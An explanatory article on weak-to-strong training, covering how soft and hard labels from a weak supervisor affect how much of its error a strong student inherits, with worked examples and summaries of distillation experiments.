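# Soft and hard weak labels, and how much of a supervisor's error passes to the student

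## Weak supervisors, strong students and two kinds of label

In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model (the strong student) learns a task from labels produced by a less capable model (the weak supervisor). Some of these labels are wrong, and nothing in the data marks which, so the student may learn the supervisor's mistakes along with the task.

The supervisor computes a probability for every possible answer. The student can learn from all of these probabilities, called a soft label, or from only the most probable answer, called a hard label. The choice of label affects how much of the supervisor's behaviour, including its errors, the student picks up.

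### From logits to labels

Most of the relevant experiments use classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A neural classifier first computes one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

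pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and pᵢ is its probability. The temperature T is normally 1. With two classes, a single logit is enough, and the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A logit of 0.20 gives a probability of 0.55, and a logit of 2.94 gives 0.95.

Suppose the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, with class 1 for correct and class 0 for incorrect. The supervisor gives class 1 a probability of 0.55 for one answer and 0.95 for another. Those two numbers are the soft labels. Thresholding keeps only the most likely class, and since both numbers lie above one half, both hard labels are 1. A student that trains on the hard labels has no way to tell that the first was close to a coin flip and the second close to certain. (Some mathematical work writes the classes as −1 and +1, and thresholding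 then means taking the sign of the supervisor's output, as in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025).)

A sampled label is easy to confuse with a hard one because it also names a single class. To produce it, a program draws the class at random according to the supervisor's probabilities. For the first answer, it would draw class 1 in 55% of cases and class 0 in the other 45%, whereas thresholding returns class 1 every time. Over many similar inputs, sampled labels preserve on average the probabilities that thresholding discards.

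Temperature changes soft labels but not hard labels. The probability of 0.95 falls to 0.81 at T = 2 and rises to 0.997 at T = 0.5, but the hard label stays the same because dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which class has the highest probability.

With many classes, a soft label records the relative probabilities of the wrong classes as well as the model's confidence in its answer. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used knowledge distillation to train small models on the "soft targets" of large ones, and noted that the probabilities of the wrong classes carry information. A good image classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. The ratio between the two reflects what the classifier has learned about which things look alike, and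 a hard label omits it. In distillation the teacher is usually the better model, and its habits are worth copying. Weak-to-strong training uses the same method, but with the weaker model as the teacher.

### The weak-to-strong setup

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, introduced the three-step setup that later experiments in this area mostly follow.

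1. Researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task. ("Pretrained" means that the model has already learned from a large body of general data, and fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task.) This model is the weak supervisor. It then labels a fresh set of examples that it did not train on.
2. They fine-tune a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels. This is the strong student.
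3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance, the strong ceiling, serves as an estimate of what the student could have done with perfect supervision.

The small model stands in for a human supervisor. Developers currently steer language models largely through human judgments of their outputs, which works when people can tell good output from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably say whether the code is safe to run or does what the user asked for, so human labels would be weak labels. Researchers can't test this case before such models exist, but they can study a similar one by having a small model supervise a large one. Because they hold back the correct answers, they can check what the student learned.

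The student could do better than its labels because a large pretrained model may already represent the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer. If so, the supervisor only has to indicate which task is meant, rather than teach it. Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student outperforms its supervisor.

The paper describes two gaps in the analogy between these experiments and humans supervising superhuman models. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, since they learn from human text, while today's large models have had no comparable training in predicting small models. Copying the supervisor may therefore be harder in these experiments than it will be when the supervisor is human. Second, pretraining data already contains human-level work on many of the test tasks, so a student's knowledge may be easier to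 draw out now than superhuman knowledge would be. Both gaps would make the experimental results look too good.

The usual score for these experiments is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right on 60% of test inputs, the ceiling model on 90% and the student on 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling model. It can also be computed from measures other than accuracy. EleutherAI, an open-source research group that repeated the setup with small public models, used the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones.

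Because PGR is a ratio, a more accurate student can have a lower PGR. In a side experiment on images, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two stronger vision models. One had a ceiling of 63.7% and reached 60.7%, a PGR of 57.8%. The other had a ceiling of 74.9% and reached 64.2%, a higher accuracy but a PGR of only 41.5%.

A high score on one task also calls for caution, because it may not carry over to other settings. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23 with a pair of small Qwen models, and a team of Claude agents raised it to 0.97. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain disappeared in production.

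### Two senses of transfer

PGR is a poor guide to what the student took from its supervisor, because it does not depend on which inputs the student gets wrong. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the 60% supervisor from the earlier example makes 40 mistakes and the 75% student makes 25. The PGR is 0.5 whether all 25 of the student's mistakes are among the supervisor's 40 or all 25 are on questions the supervisor answered correctly.

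A more direct description starts from the supervisor's error function, which is its output minus the correct output for each input. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, write the supervisor as g = f + e, where f is the correct function and e is the error function. If an answer is incorrect (f = 0) and the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.55, the error is +0.55. If the answer is correct (f = 1), the error is −0.45, even though the supervisor's decision is right. Thresholding changes the error function by turning the 0.55 into 1, so the first error grows to +1 and the second becomes 0.

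The whole function matters because errors form patterns across inputs. A supervisor might overrate long answers, for example, or make random mistakes. In the theory that Li and Cai build on, a student inherits the parts of the error function that it can represent and may filter out the rest. The transmitted error is the part that appears in the trained student.

"How much transfers" can still mean two different things. One is how often the student repeats the supervisor's wrong decisions. The measure for this is agreement on the test inputs the supervisor gets wrong, which is the share of those inputs where the student picks the same class as the supervisor. Inputs the supervisor gets right are left out because two models that are often right will often agree for that reason alone. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three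 independently trained models that have accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 75% and 95% models must agree on at least 70% of inputs, while the 55% and 95% models can agree on at most 60%.

If a student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, the two must share some wrong answers. For example, if the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and overall agreement is 70%, they can both be right on at most 60% of inputs, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 10%, however many classes the task has. Burns and colleagues used this reasoning when they observed that agreement in plain fine-tuning often exceeded the supervisor's accuracy. They also measured agreement on the supervisor's mistakes separately.

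In the other sense of transfer, called fidelity, the student reproduces the supervisor's probabilities, whether or not they are correct. Stanton and colleagues measure fidelity with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. Researchers use the term inconsistently. Stanton and colleagues also count agreement on the top class as a measure of fidelity, and *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses only top-class agreement. From here on, agreement refers to matching decisions and fidelity to matching probabilities.

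Fidelity and agreement on mistakes can differ sharply, so an experiment that reports only one of them doesn't establish the other. Suppose the supervisor gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.55 of being correct. One student gives it 0.48, so it chooses the other answer and is right, but its probabilities are still close to the supervisor's, with a KL divergence of about 0.01. A second student gives the wrong answer 0.99. Its divergence is about 1.39, well over a hundred times larger, so it has much lower fidelity even though it is the only one of the two that repeats the supervisor's mistake.

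### Calibration, and what soft labels might do

How useful a supervisor's probabilities are to the student depends on whether the supervisor is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct.

Calibration describes groups of predictions and guarantees nothing about any single one. If a calibrated supervisor labels 200 answers as correct, 100 of them at 0.55 and 100 at 0.95, it will be wrong on about 45 of the first hundred and 5 of the second. Those 5 are confident mistakes, wrong predictions to which the supervisor gives high probability, and even perfect calibration does not remove them. If the supervisor is instead overconfident and only 75 of the second hundred are right, the gap between confidence and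 accuracy in that group is 0.20. Guo and colleagues average such gaps over all confidence levels, weighted by the number of predictions at each, to get the expected calibration error, which is 0.10 here.

Calibration varies between models. Guo and colleagues found that the deep image classifiers of their day were far more confident than accurate, and that choosing a single suitable temperature corrected most of the problem on most datasets without changing any decisions. Burns and colleagues report that their weak labels were typically well calibrated.

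For the calibrated supervisor with 200 labels, thresholding would give the student 200 identical labels, 50 of them wrong and none marked as doubtful. The soft labels place 45 of those 50 mistakes in the group at 0.55. If something else the student has learned, in pretraining for example, favours a different answer, training on a label of 0.55 would do little to override it. This is why soft labels might be expected to help the student avoid repeating its supervisor's errors.

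The argument against soft labels is that they describe the supervisor in more detail, which may also help the student learn its errors. Hinton and colleagues argued that soft targets with widely spread probabilities carry much more information per example than hard ones, so a small model can often learn from far less data. That helps when the teacher is good, but with a weak supervisor the student might also need fewer examples to learn the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues expect that, given unlimited data, a student that simply fits weak labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly and end with a PGR of zero. In EleutherAI's Bayesian account, the training data is better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules than for the truth, and the student improves on its supervisor only because its prior favours the truth. Soft labels could strengthen the evidence for the flawed rules.

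The extra information in soft labels could help a student avoid its supervisor's mistakes or help it copy them. The effect may differ between the two senses of transfer, because a student could match the supervisor's probabilities more closely and still repeat fewer of its wrong decisions.

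## How soft and hard labels act on a student in training

Soft and hard labels usually enter training through the same loss function, the cross-entropy. In a binary task, let q be the label and p the probability that the student currently gives to class 1. The loss on one example is

L = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The student computes p from its logit z with the sigmoid function. Gradient descent changes the student's weights in the direction that lowers the loss, so its effect depends on how the loss changes with z. The derivative of the loss with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), and the derivative of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). Their product is

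dL/dz = p − q

Hinton and colleagues give the same result for any number of classes, with one such difference per logit (they swap the letters p and q). A training step therefore moves the logit in proportion to q − p, the gap between the label and the student's current probability. The table gives this gap for soft labels of 0.55 and 0.95, and for the hard label of 1 that replaces both after thresholding.

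| Student's current p | Soft label 0.55 | Soft label 0.95 | Hard label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.35 | +0.75 | +0.80 |
| 0.50 | +0.05 | +0.45 | +0.50 |
| 0.70 | −0.15 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| 0.97 | −0.42 | −0.02 | +0.03 |

A soft label of 0.95 has almost the same effect as a hard label until the student itself becomes confident. A soft label of 0.55 has a tenth of the hard label's effect on a student at 0.50, and it lowers the logit of a student at 0.70, where the hard label would raise it. Training on a soft label stops moving the logit once it reaches 0.20 for the 0.55 label or 2.94 for the 0.95 label. With a hard label, the logit keeps growing, ever more slowly, for as long as training lasts, because the student's probability never quite reaches 1.

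Suppose class 1 is the wrong answer and the pretrained student gives it probability p = 0.20, so it starts out answering correctly. If each step changes the logit by a tenth of q − p, where q is the label, the student switches to the wrong answer after about 21 steps with the hard label, 23 with a soft label of 0.95, and 84 with a soft label of 0.55. So on a single example, a soft label delays the student in copying a mistake much more when the supervisor is unsure than when it is confident. In a real network, examples share weights, so the effects of similar inputs add up, including those of similar confident mistakes.

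### The limit in which both labels copy every decision

If a student has unlimited data and can represent any function, it can fit each input separately, choosing the probability p that makes the average gradient zero. With soft labels, p ends up exactly equal to the supervisor's probability q. With hard labels, p goes to 1 where q is above one half and to 0 where q is below it.

These two students differ greatly in fidelity but make the same decisions, because thresholding the supervisor's probabilities gives the same classes as thresholding zeros and ones. Both repeat all of the supervisor's wrong decisions, so their PGR is 0, as Burns and colleagues expected. If soft and hard labels lead to different decisions in an experiment, something must have kept training from reaching this limit: too little data, a student that cannot represent the supervisor's errors, early stopping, or pretrained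 knowledge that the labels have not overwritten.

Researchers in weak-to-strong work typically use early stopping, training the student on the weak labels for only a few epochs (passes through the data). *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses this procedure in a regression setting and treats it as mixing two sources of evidence, the data behind the base model and the weak labels. Both sources are biased, and mixing them does not in general give an estimate that converges to the correct function as the data grows. Early stopping can therefore leave the student better than its supervisor, but more weak labels will not remove the remaining error.

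### Sampled labels and thresholded labels

Sampled labels preserve the supervisor's probabilities because the cross-entropy is linear in the label. A sampled label y equals 1 with probability q, so its average is q and the average loss equals the loss on the soft label. The average gradient is also the same, p − q. Sampling only adds noise, since each single gradient is p − y, with variance q(1 − q). Thresholding adds no noise but changes the target. For an input to which the supervisor gives 0.55, and a student at p = 0.50, the three kinds of label compare as follows.

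| Label | Average gradient | Standard deviation | Student's p in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | −0.05 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Sampled | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Thresholded | −0.50 | 0 | 1 |

With sampled labels, the noise in the average gradient shrinks to the size of the gradient itself after about 100 similar inputs. The noise stops mattering with enough data, but a student trained on thresholded labels won't return to 0.55 however much data it gets.

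The labels in an ordinary dataset are in effect sampled. If 80% of the images that look a certain way show a cat, the dataset labels each one as cat or not, rather than recording the 80% probability. *A statistical perspective on distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) uses this to explain why soft labels work. A "Bayes teacher", which gives the true class probabilities, lowers the variance of the student's objective. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this follows from the law of total variance. The loss varies with which inputs are in the training set and with the random draw of their labels, and soft labels remove the second source of variation.

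No real teacher gives the true probabilities. Menon and colleagues describe a trade-off between the variance that a teacher removes and the bias that its errors add. On this account, the best teacher is the one with the best probability estimates, and *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that this need not be the most accurate teacher. A weak supervisor's soft labels are free of sampling noise, but they give the supervisor's probabilities rather than the true ones.

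Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how much faster a student learns a teacher's probabilities from soft labels than from hard ones. Their student learns a separate distribution over A classes for each of S possible inputs, using n labelled samples. With hard labels, which are sampled from the teacher's distribution, the student's worst-case distance from the teacher shrinks like √(SA/n), so halving it takes four times as many samples. With full soft labels, it shrinks like S/n, so halving it takes only twice as many. This second rate doesn't depend on the number of classes because a single soft label gives the teacher's whole distribution for that input, so the only remaining error is on inputs the student has never seen. The advantage of soft labels is smaller when the teacher is nearly certain of everything, because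 the sampled labels then have little randomness to average out.

Zhao and Zhu also study an intermediate case in which the student receives a sampled label and the teacher's probability for that label alone. An early GPT-3 API returned this kind of information about generated text. Weighting each example's loss by this probability is the obvious way to use it, but it makes the student converge to the squares of the teacher's probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, instead of the probabilities themselves. A teacher's 0.55 becomes 0.60 and its 0.95 becomes 0.997, which is the same as sharpening the labels at a temperature of 0.5.

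In *Learning with Confidence*, de Vries and Thierens (2024) simulated between 4 and 10,000 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds and estimated the centre of each cloud, using either the class each point came from (hard labels) or its exact class probabilities (soft labels). The soft labels gave better estimates at every sample size, but their advantage was largest in small samples and almost disappeared in large ones. De Vries and Thierens explain this by treating one soft label of 75% to 25% as equivalent to four hard-labelled points at the same spot, three of one class and one of the other. When they added random errors to the soft labels only, the hard labels gave better estimates beyond roughly 50 samples. This result does not apply directly to weak supervision, where the hard labels come from the same flawed supervisor as the soft ones.

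*Distilling Double Descent* (2021) directly compares thresholded and soft labels on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Students trained on a teacher's thresholded predictions did well, but those trained on its raw probabilities had lower test error. Both kinds of label give the same decisions, so the difference reflects training that stops short of the limit. The lower test error doesn't establish that the soft-label students repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

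### A supervisor with two weights

With a small linear model, we can trace an error from the supervisor to an input the student has never seen. Suppose the supervisor weights the two features of each input by 1 and −2, so its logit is x₁ − 2x₂. On the input (1, 0), the logit is 1 and the probability of class 1 is 0.731. On (0, 1), the logit is −2 and the probability is 0.119.

If a student with the same two features trains on these two soft labels until the loss stops falling, it has to match both logits, so it ends with the supervisor's exact weights, 1 and −2. The thresholded labels, 1 and 0, determine only the signs of the weights, so any positive first weight with any negative second weight fits them.

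Now let the correct weights be 2 and −1. The supervisor is then right on both training inputs but wrong on (1, 1), where the correct logit is +1 and the supervisor's is −1. The soft-label student makes the same mistake, even though both training labels favored the correct class. If the hard-label student's weights start at zero, they end up equal in size and opposite in sign, which gives a logit of 0 on (1, 1). If pretraining gave it a weight of 0.5 on the first feature, that weight stays larger throughout training, and the student gets (1, 1) right. Training on soft labels removes this initial advantage. This is the reverse of the single-example case, where the soft label gave the student's prior knowledge more time.

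More hard labels near the boundary would bring the student's decisions closer to the supervisor's. The supervisor puts (1.9, 1) in class 0 and (2.1, 1) in class 1, so a student that fits both labels must have a second weight between 1.9 and 2.1 times the size of the first. Labels for inputs even closer to the boundary would narrow this range further. Hard labels don't determine the overall scale of the weights, but the scale doesn't affect decisions.

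Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved the general version for linear binary classifiers. A student that starts with all its weights at zero and trains to convergence on soft labels recovers the teacher's weights exactly if it has at least as many examples as there are input dimensions. With fewer examples, it learns only the part of the teacher's weight vector that lies in the directions the examples span. From (1, 0) alone, the student above would learn the weights 1 and 0.

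Phuong and Lampert call a related property strong monotonicity, meaning that an additional soft-labelled example never increases the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's. With hard labels, a new example can increase that angle. They present the property as an advantage, which it is when the teacher is good. When the supervisor is flawed, each extra soft label brings the student closer to the supervisor's flaws or leaves it as close as before.

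There are two reasons not to expect such exact copying from a large pretrained student. First, the theorem assumes that student and teacher share the same input features, whereas a strong model has its own features and may be unable to express some of the supervisor's errors. Theory for nonlinear students also tends to assume a specific form of teacher. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024), for example, studies a two-layer student that learns from the limit of an infinitely wide network. Second, a large model has far more weights than there are weak labels, which resembles the case with too few examples. Gradient descent on a linear model changes the weights only in directions that the examples span, so the pretrained weights stay the same in all other directions under either kind of label.

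### Temperature

Raising the temperature makes training more sensitive to differences between logits that ordinary probabilities compress. For example, a supervisor might give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.999 to two inputs on which the student is undecided. At the normal temperature of 1, the gaps q − p are almost the same, at 0.450 and 0.499, but the supervisor's logits are much further apart, at 2.94 and 6.91.

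In distillation, the same temperature T usually applies to both models during training. Hinton and colleagues showed that when T is large compared with the logits, the gradient on each logit becomes approximately

(zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N T²)

where zᵢ is the student's logit, vᵢ the teacher's and N the number of classes. Training then works like a least-squares fit of the student's logits to the teacher's, and the input at 0.999 has more than twice the effect of the one at 0.95. Because the gradient shrinks with the square of the temperature, they multiply this loss by T² when they combine it with a loss on correct labels.

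The derivation assumes that each model's logits average zero on every input. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, found that the average of the student's logits drifts away from zero as the temperature T rises. A very high temperature therefore comes close to logit matching but doesn't fully achieve it, and a squared-error loss on the logits matches the student's to the teacher's more closely.

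They also worked out the opposite limit, where T goes to zero. The gradient, suitably rescaled, then depends only on whether the student and teacher have the same top class, and it is zero when they do. This resembles training on thresholded labels, except that a student trained on hard labels at the normal temperature keeps becoming more confident after its decision matches the label.

Whether a high temperature helps seems to depend on the quality of the teacher. Kim and colleagues trained a student network on the outputs of a larger one, using CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With a fully trained teacher, the student's accuracy rose from 72.9% at T = 1 to 75.2% at T = 20, and to 75.5% with direct logit matching. They then used a teacher whose training they had stopped after 10 epochs, when it had only 53.8% accuracy on its own training data. The order reversed, with the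 student reaching 52.1% at T = 0.5, 49.7% at T = 20 and 49.2% with direct logit matching. They argue that matching labels ignores the unreliable detail in a poor teacher's logits. The differences are modest, but the result fits the worry that more detailed labels from a weak supervisor pass on more of its errors.

The best temperature also depends on the student's capacity. In experiments on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that all temperatures above 8 gave similar results for students with at least 300 units in each hidden layer. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked clearly better than higher or lower ones. They took this to suggest that a very small student does better when it ignores the teacher's most negative logits, which ordinary training hardly constrains and which may be mostly noise.

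### Two classes and many classes

A higher temperature also makes the ranking of the wrong classes more visible in a multi-class soft label. In an example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), a temperature of 3 softens a teacher's probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 to 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14. A binary task has only one wrong answer, and its probability is one minus that of the right answer, so a soft label adds only a confidence to the decision.

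Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, argue that this makes distillation much less efficient in binary tasks. The information in a hard label grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, while the information soft labels give about how the teacher generalises grows in proportion to the number of classes. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, another set of small images, into two groups of five. A student trained on correct binary labels reached 89.1% accuracy, and ordinary distillation from a binary teacher raised this to 90.1%. They then had the teacher learn its own division of each group into five subclasses, and trained the student on the ten resulting probabilities. This increased the gain over correct labels from 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points.

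A decomposition in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (Sugiyama and Uchida, 2025) leads to a similar conclusion. They add information to a hard label to make it soft, then split the soft label's distance from the true class probabilities into two terms. The first depends on how well the soft label divides probability among the other classes, and the second on how well it estimates the probability of the labelled class. They regard the division among the other classes as the essential part of the extra supervision. With two classes, there is only one other class, so the first term is zero and only the error in the labelled class's probability remains.

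Weak-to-strong experiments often use binary tasks, where findings from classifiers with 100 or 1,000 classes may overstate both the benefits and the harms of soft labels. A confidence was still enough to produce the one-point gain in the experiment by Müller and colleagues, and two confidences were enough to copy the whole supervisor in the two-weight example.

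## What distillation experiments show about copying a teacher

In the two-weight example, a student copied its supervisor completely from two soft labels. Distillation experiments, most of them on image classifiers and published between 2015 and 2023, test how far neural networks do the same. Almost all start with a good teacher, and they tend to compare its soft labels with the correct labels rather than with the teacher's own thresholded decisions. That comparison isolates the effect of softness only when the teacher's decisions are all correct.

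### A digit the student never saw

Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors when it learned from the correct labels alone. When it also had to match the large network's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74.

They then removed every image of a 3 from the transfer set, the set of inputs that the teacher labels for the student. The student still made only 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of the errors came from a single number, the bias for class 3, which is a constant that the network adds to that class's logit. It was much too low. After the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student made 109 errors and recognised 98.6% of the threes. (They chose the value 3.5 because it gave the best test results, so these figures are slightly flattering.)

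The student learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's labels for other digits. The teacher might give one image of a 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and reverse these values for another 2. At a temperature of 1, such small numbers have almost no effect on training. At a temperature of 20, the label for the first image makes class 3 half as probable as class 2, and class 7 about a third as probable as class 2. If the teacher's labels were thresholded, no label would be a 3, so every training step would push the logit of class 3 down.

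In a more extreme version, the transfer set contained only 7s and 8s. The student got 47.3% of the test digits wrong, but this fell to 13.2% after the researchers lowered the biases of those two classes. A teacher that misread some 3s could presumably have passed on that flaw in the same way, even to a student trained without any 3s.

Hinton and colleagues also trained a speech recognition network with 85 million parameters to assign each short frame of sound to one of 14,000 classes. With all of the roughly 700 million training frames, it classified 58.9% of test frames correctly. With 3% of the frames and the correct labels, accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then dropped sharply, so they had to stop training early. With the same 3% and soft labels, the network reached 57.0% and needed no early stopping.

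The 12.5-point difference does not come from softness alone, because the soft labels came from a model trained on all the data and carried some of what it had learned from the other 97%. Thresholded labels from that model would have carried some of it too. A model trained on the full set classified only 63.4% of its own training frames correctly, so its thresholded labels would have differed from the correct ones on more than a third of them. The experiment did not include a student trained on such labels, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on the probabilities.

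### Where the gain comes from

Hinton and colleagues credited much of the benefit of distillation to the probabilities of the wrong classes. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues tested this in *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018) by scrambling those probabilities. They used self-distillation, in which the student has the same architecture as its teacher but starts from new random weights. On CIFAR-100, students trained only on their teachers' probabilities made fewer errors than the teachers.

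For another group of students, the researchers shuffled the teacher's probabilities among all the classes except the top one. A shuffled label keeps the teacher's top class and its probability, but no longer records which classes resemble each other. A third group trained on only the correct labels, with each image weighted by the teacher's highest probability, so images the teacher was unsure about counted less. The table gives test errors in percent for four sizes of network.

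| Network | Teacher | Soft labels | Shuffled soft labels | Correct labels weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

On average, soft labels lowered the error by 0.99 percentage points, shuffled labels by 0.38 and confidence weighting by 0.11. So a little over a third of the gain remains when the label no longer shows which wrong class is more plausible. A binary task has only one wrong class, so there is nothing to shuffle, and this remaining part of the gain is probably the most one could hope for.

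Furlanello and colleagues note that their teachers generally reach 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training images they labelled, so thresholding the teachers' outputs would have given back the correct labels. In their language-model experiments, where the teacher was far from fitting its training text, students did well only if the loss also included the correct labels.

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, gave a different account of the gain. Label smoothing is a standard way to reduce overfitting. It mixes each correct label q with a small share α of the uniform distribution u, which gives every class the same probability:

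q′ = (1 − α) q + α u

Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, the loss on q′ splits into the ordinary loss on the correct label and a loss that pulls the student towards u. The usual distillation loss has the same form, with the teacher's probabilities in place of u. Label smoothing is therefore equivalent to distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability, and a real teacher might help partly because it smooths the labels, regardless of what it has learned.

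If so, a bad teacher should still help. Yuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for one epoch, reaching 15.48% accuracy, and used it to teach two better networks. They also constructed an artificial teacher that gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other 99 classes, and softened its labels at a temperature of 20 or more. At 20, the correct class has a probability of only 1.6%, and each of the others has 1.0%. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the student's accuracy.

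| Student (accuracy without a teacher) | Fully trained teacher | One-epoch teacher | Invented teacher | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (68.38%) | +2.67 | +2.27 | +2.50 | +0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 (70.34%) | +1.71 | +1.48 | +1.75 | +0.49 |

The one-epoch teacher, wrong on about 85% of images, gave the student about 85% of the gain that a fully trained teacher did. But the correct labels stayed in the loss throughout, and the teacher's probabilities only supplemented them, so the result doesn't show that a supervisor's errors do little harm. Weak-to-strong training has no correct labels, which makes it closer to the experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a student learned only from a half-trained teacher and did far worse than with a good one.

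Smoothing does not explain the whole gain either. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) compared a teacher trained with label smoothing to one trained with dropout, another technique against overfitting. The teacher trained with label smoothing had a slightly lower test error, 0.59%, but its student had an error of 0.91%, much worse than the other teacher's student. Label smoothing trains a teacher to give all the wrong classes equal probability, which would erase the differences between them that a student could learn from.

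### Students that do not match their teachers

A student with its teacher's architecture could in principle reproduce the teacher's probabilities exactly. Stanton and colleagues found one setting in which the student copies nearly every decision. They trained the teacher, a small digit-reading network called LeNet-5, on only 200 images, reaching a test accuracy of 84% to 86%. This teacher then labelled the full set of 60,000 training digits and up to 700,000 further images for an identical student. With enough of these labels, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images.

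This experiment is the closest of all theirs to weak supervision, because the teacher was poor and labelled a great many images it had not trained on. The teacher was wrong on at least 14% of the test images, and the student's label differed from the teacher's on less than 1%. The student must therefore have repeated more than 90% of the teacher's mistakes.

On CIFAR-100, by contrast, a student using a deeper network called ResNet-56 agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the transfer set. With few added images, the student was more accurate than its teacher, but adding more raised agreement and lowered the student's accuracy. When the teacher was an average of three networks, and so better than any one of them, more agreement came with slightly higher accuracy. Copying helped when the teacher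 was more accurate than the student would have been on its own, which is the reverse of a strong student with a weak supervisor.

Some of the remaining agreement between student and teacher does not come from copying. As a control, Stanton and colleagues tested students of a different, independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did, because all the models were fairly accurate.

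The researchers then looked for the cause of the low agreement. Larger students did little better, and similar problems appeared with another architecture, on ImageNet and in classifying film reviews. Supplying more or different images helped only a little. When the teacher was an average of five networks, the best of many ways of altering the images gave 86% agreement, compared with 84.5% for ordinary cropping and flipping at a temperature of 4.

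The student did not match the teacher even on the images it trained on. In a simplified test with the smaller ResNet-20, agreement on the training images was 78.95% after 300 epochs and only 83.3% after 5,000. A perfect solution existed, since the student could have had the teacher's weights. To see why gradient descent missed it, Stanton and colleagues started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Training settled on a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%. Starting the student from the teacher's own initial random weights made no difference.

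They conclude that the obstacle is optimisation. Gradient descent ends in a region of weights where the loss is fairly low but the student's outputs differ from the teacher's. The same obstacle may limit how closely a large pretrained student copies its supervisor, since there is no particular reason for it to start near the supervisor's solution and the two usually differ in size. It would not stop a linear classifier on fixed features from copying its supervisor, because the cross-entropy of such a model is convex and has no separate regions where training can get stuck. This is why Phuong and Lampert could guarantee an exact copy in their theorem.

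### Exaggerated confidence

Stanton and colleagues averaged over all inputs, which hides where a student differs from its teacher. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared the two models input by input in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, which covers more than 20 settings with images and text. They converted both models' probabilities for the teacher's top class into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). In a binary task, this is the logit of that class.

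In most settings, the student exaggerated the teacher's confidence levels. On image tasks, it was even less confident than the teacher when the teacher's confidence was low, and on most text tasks, it was even more confident when the teacher's confidence was high. Self-distillation produced the same pattern, so a lack of capacity cannot explain it.

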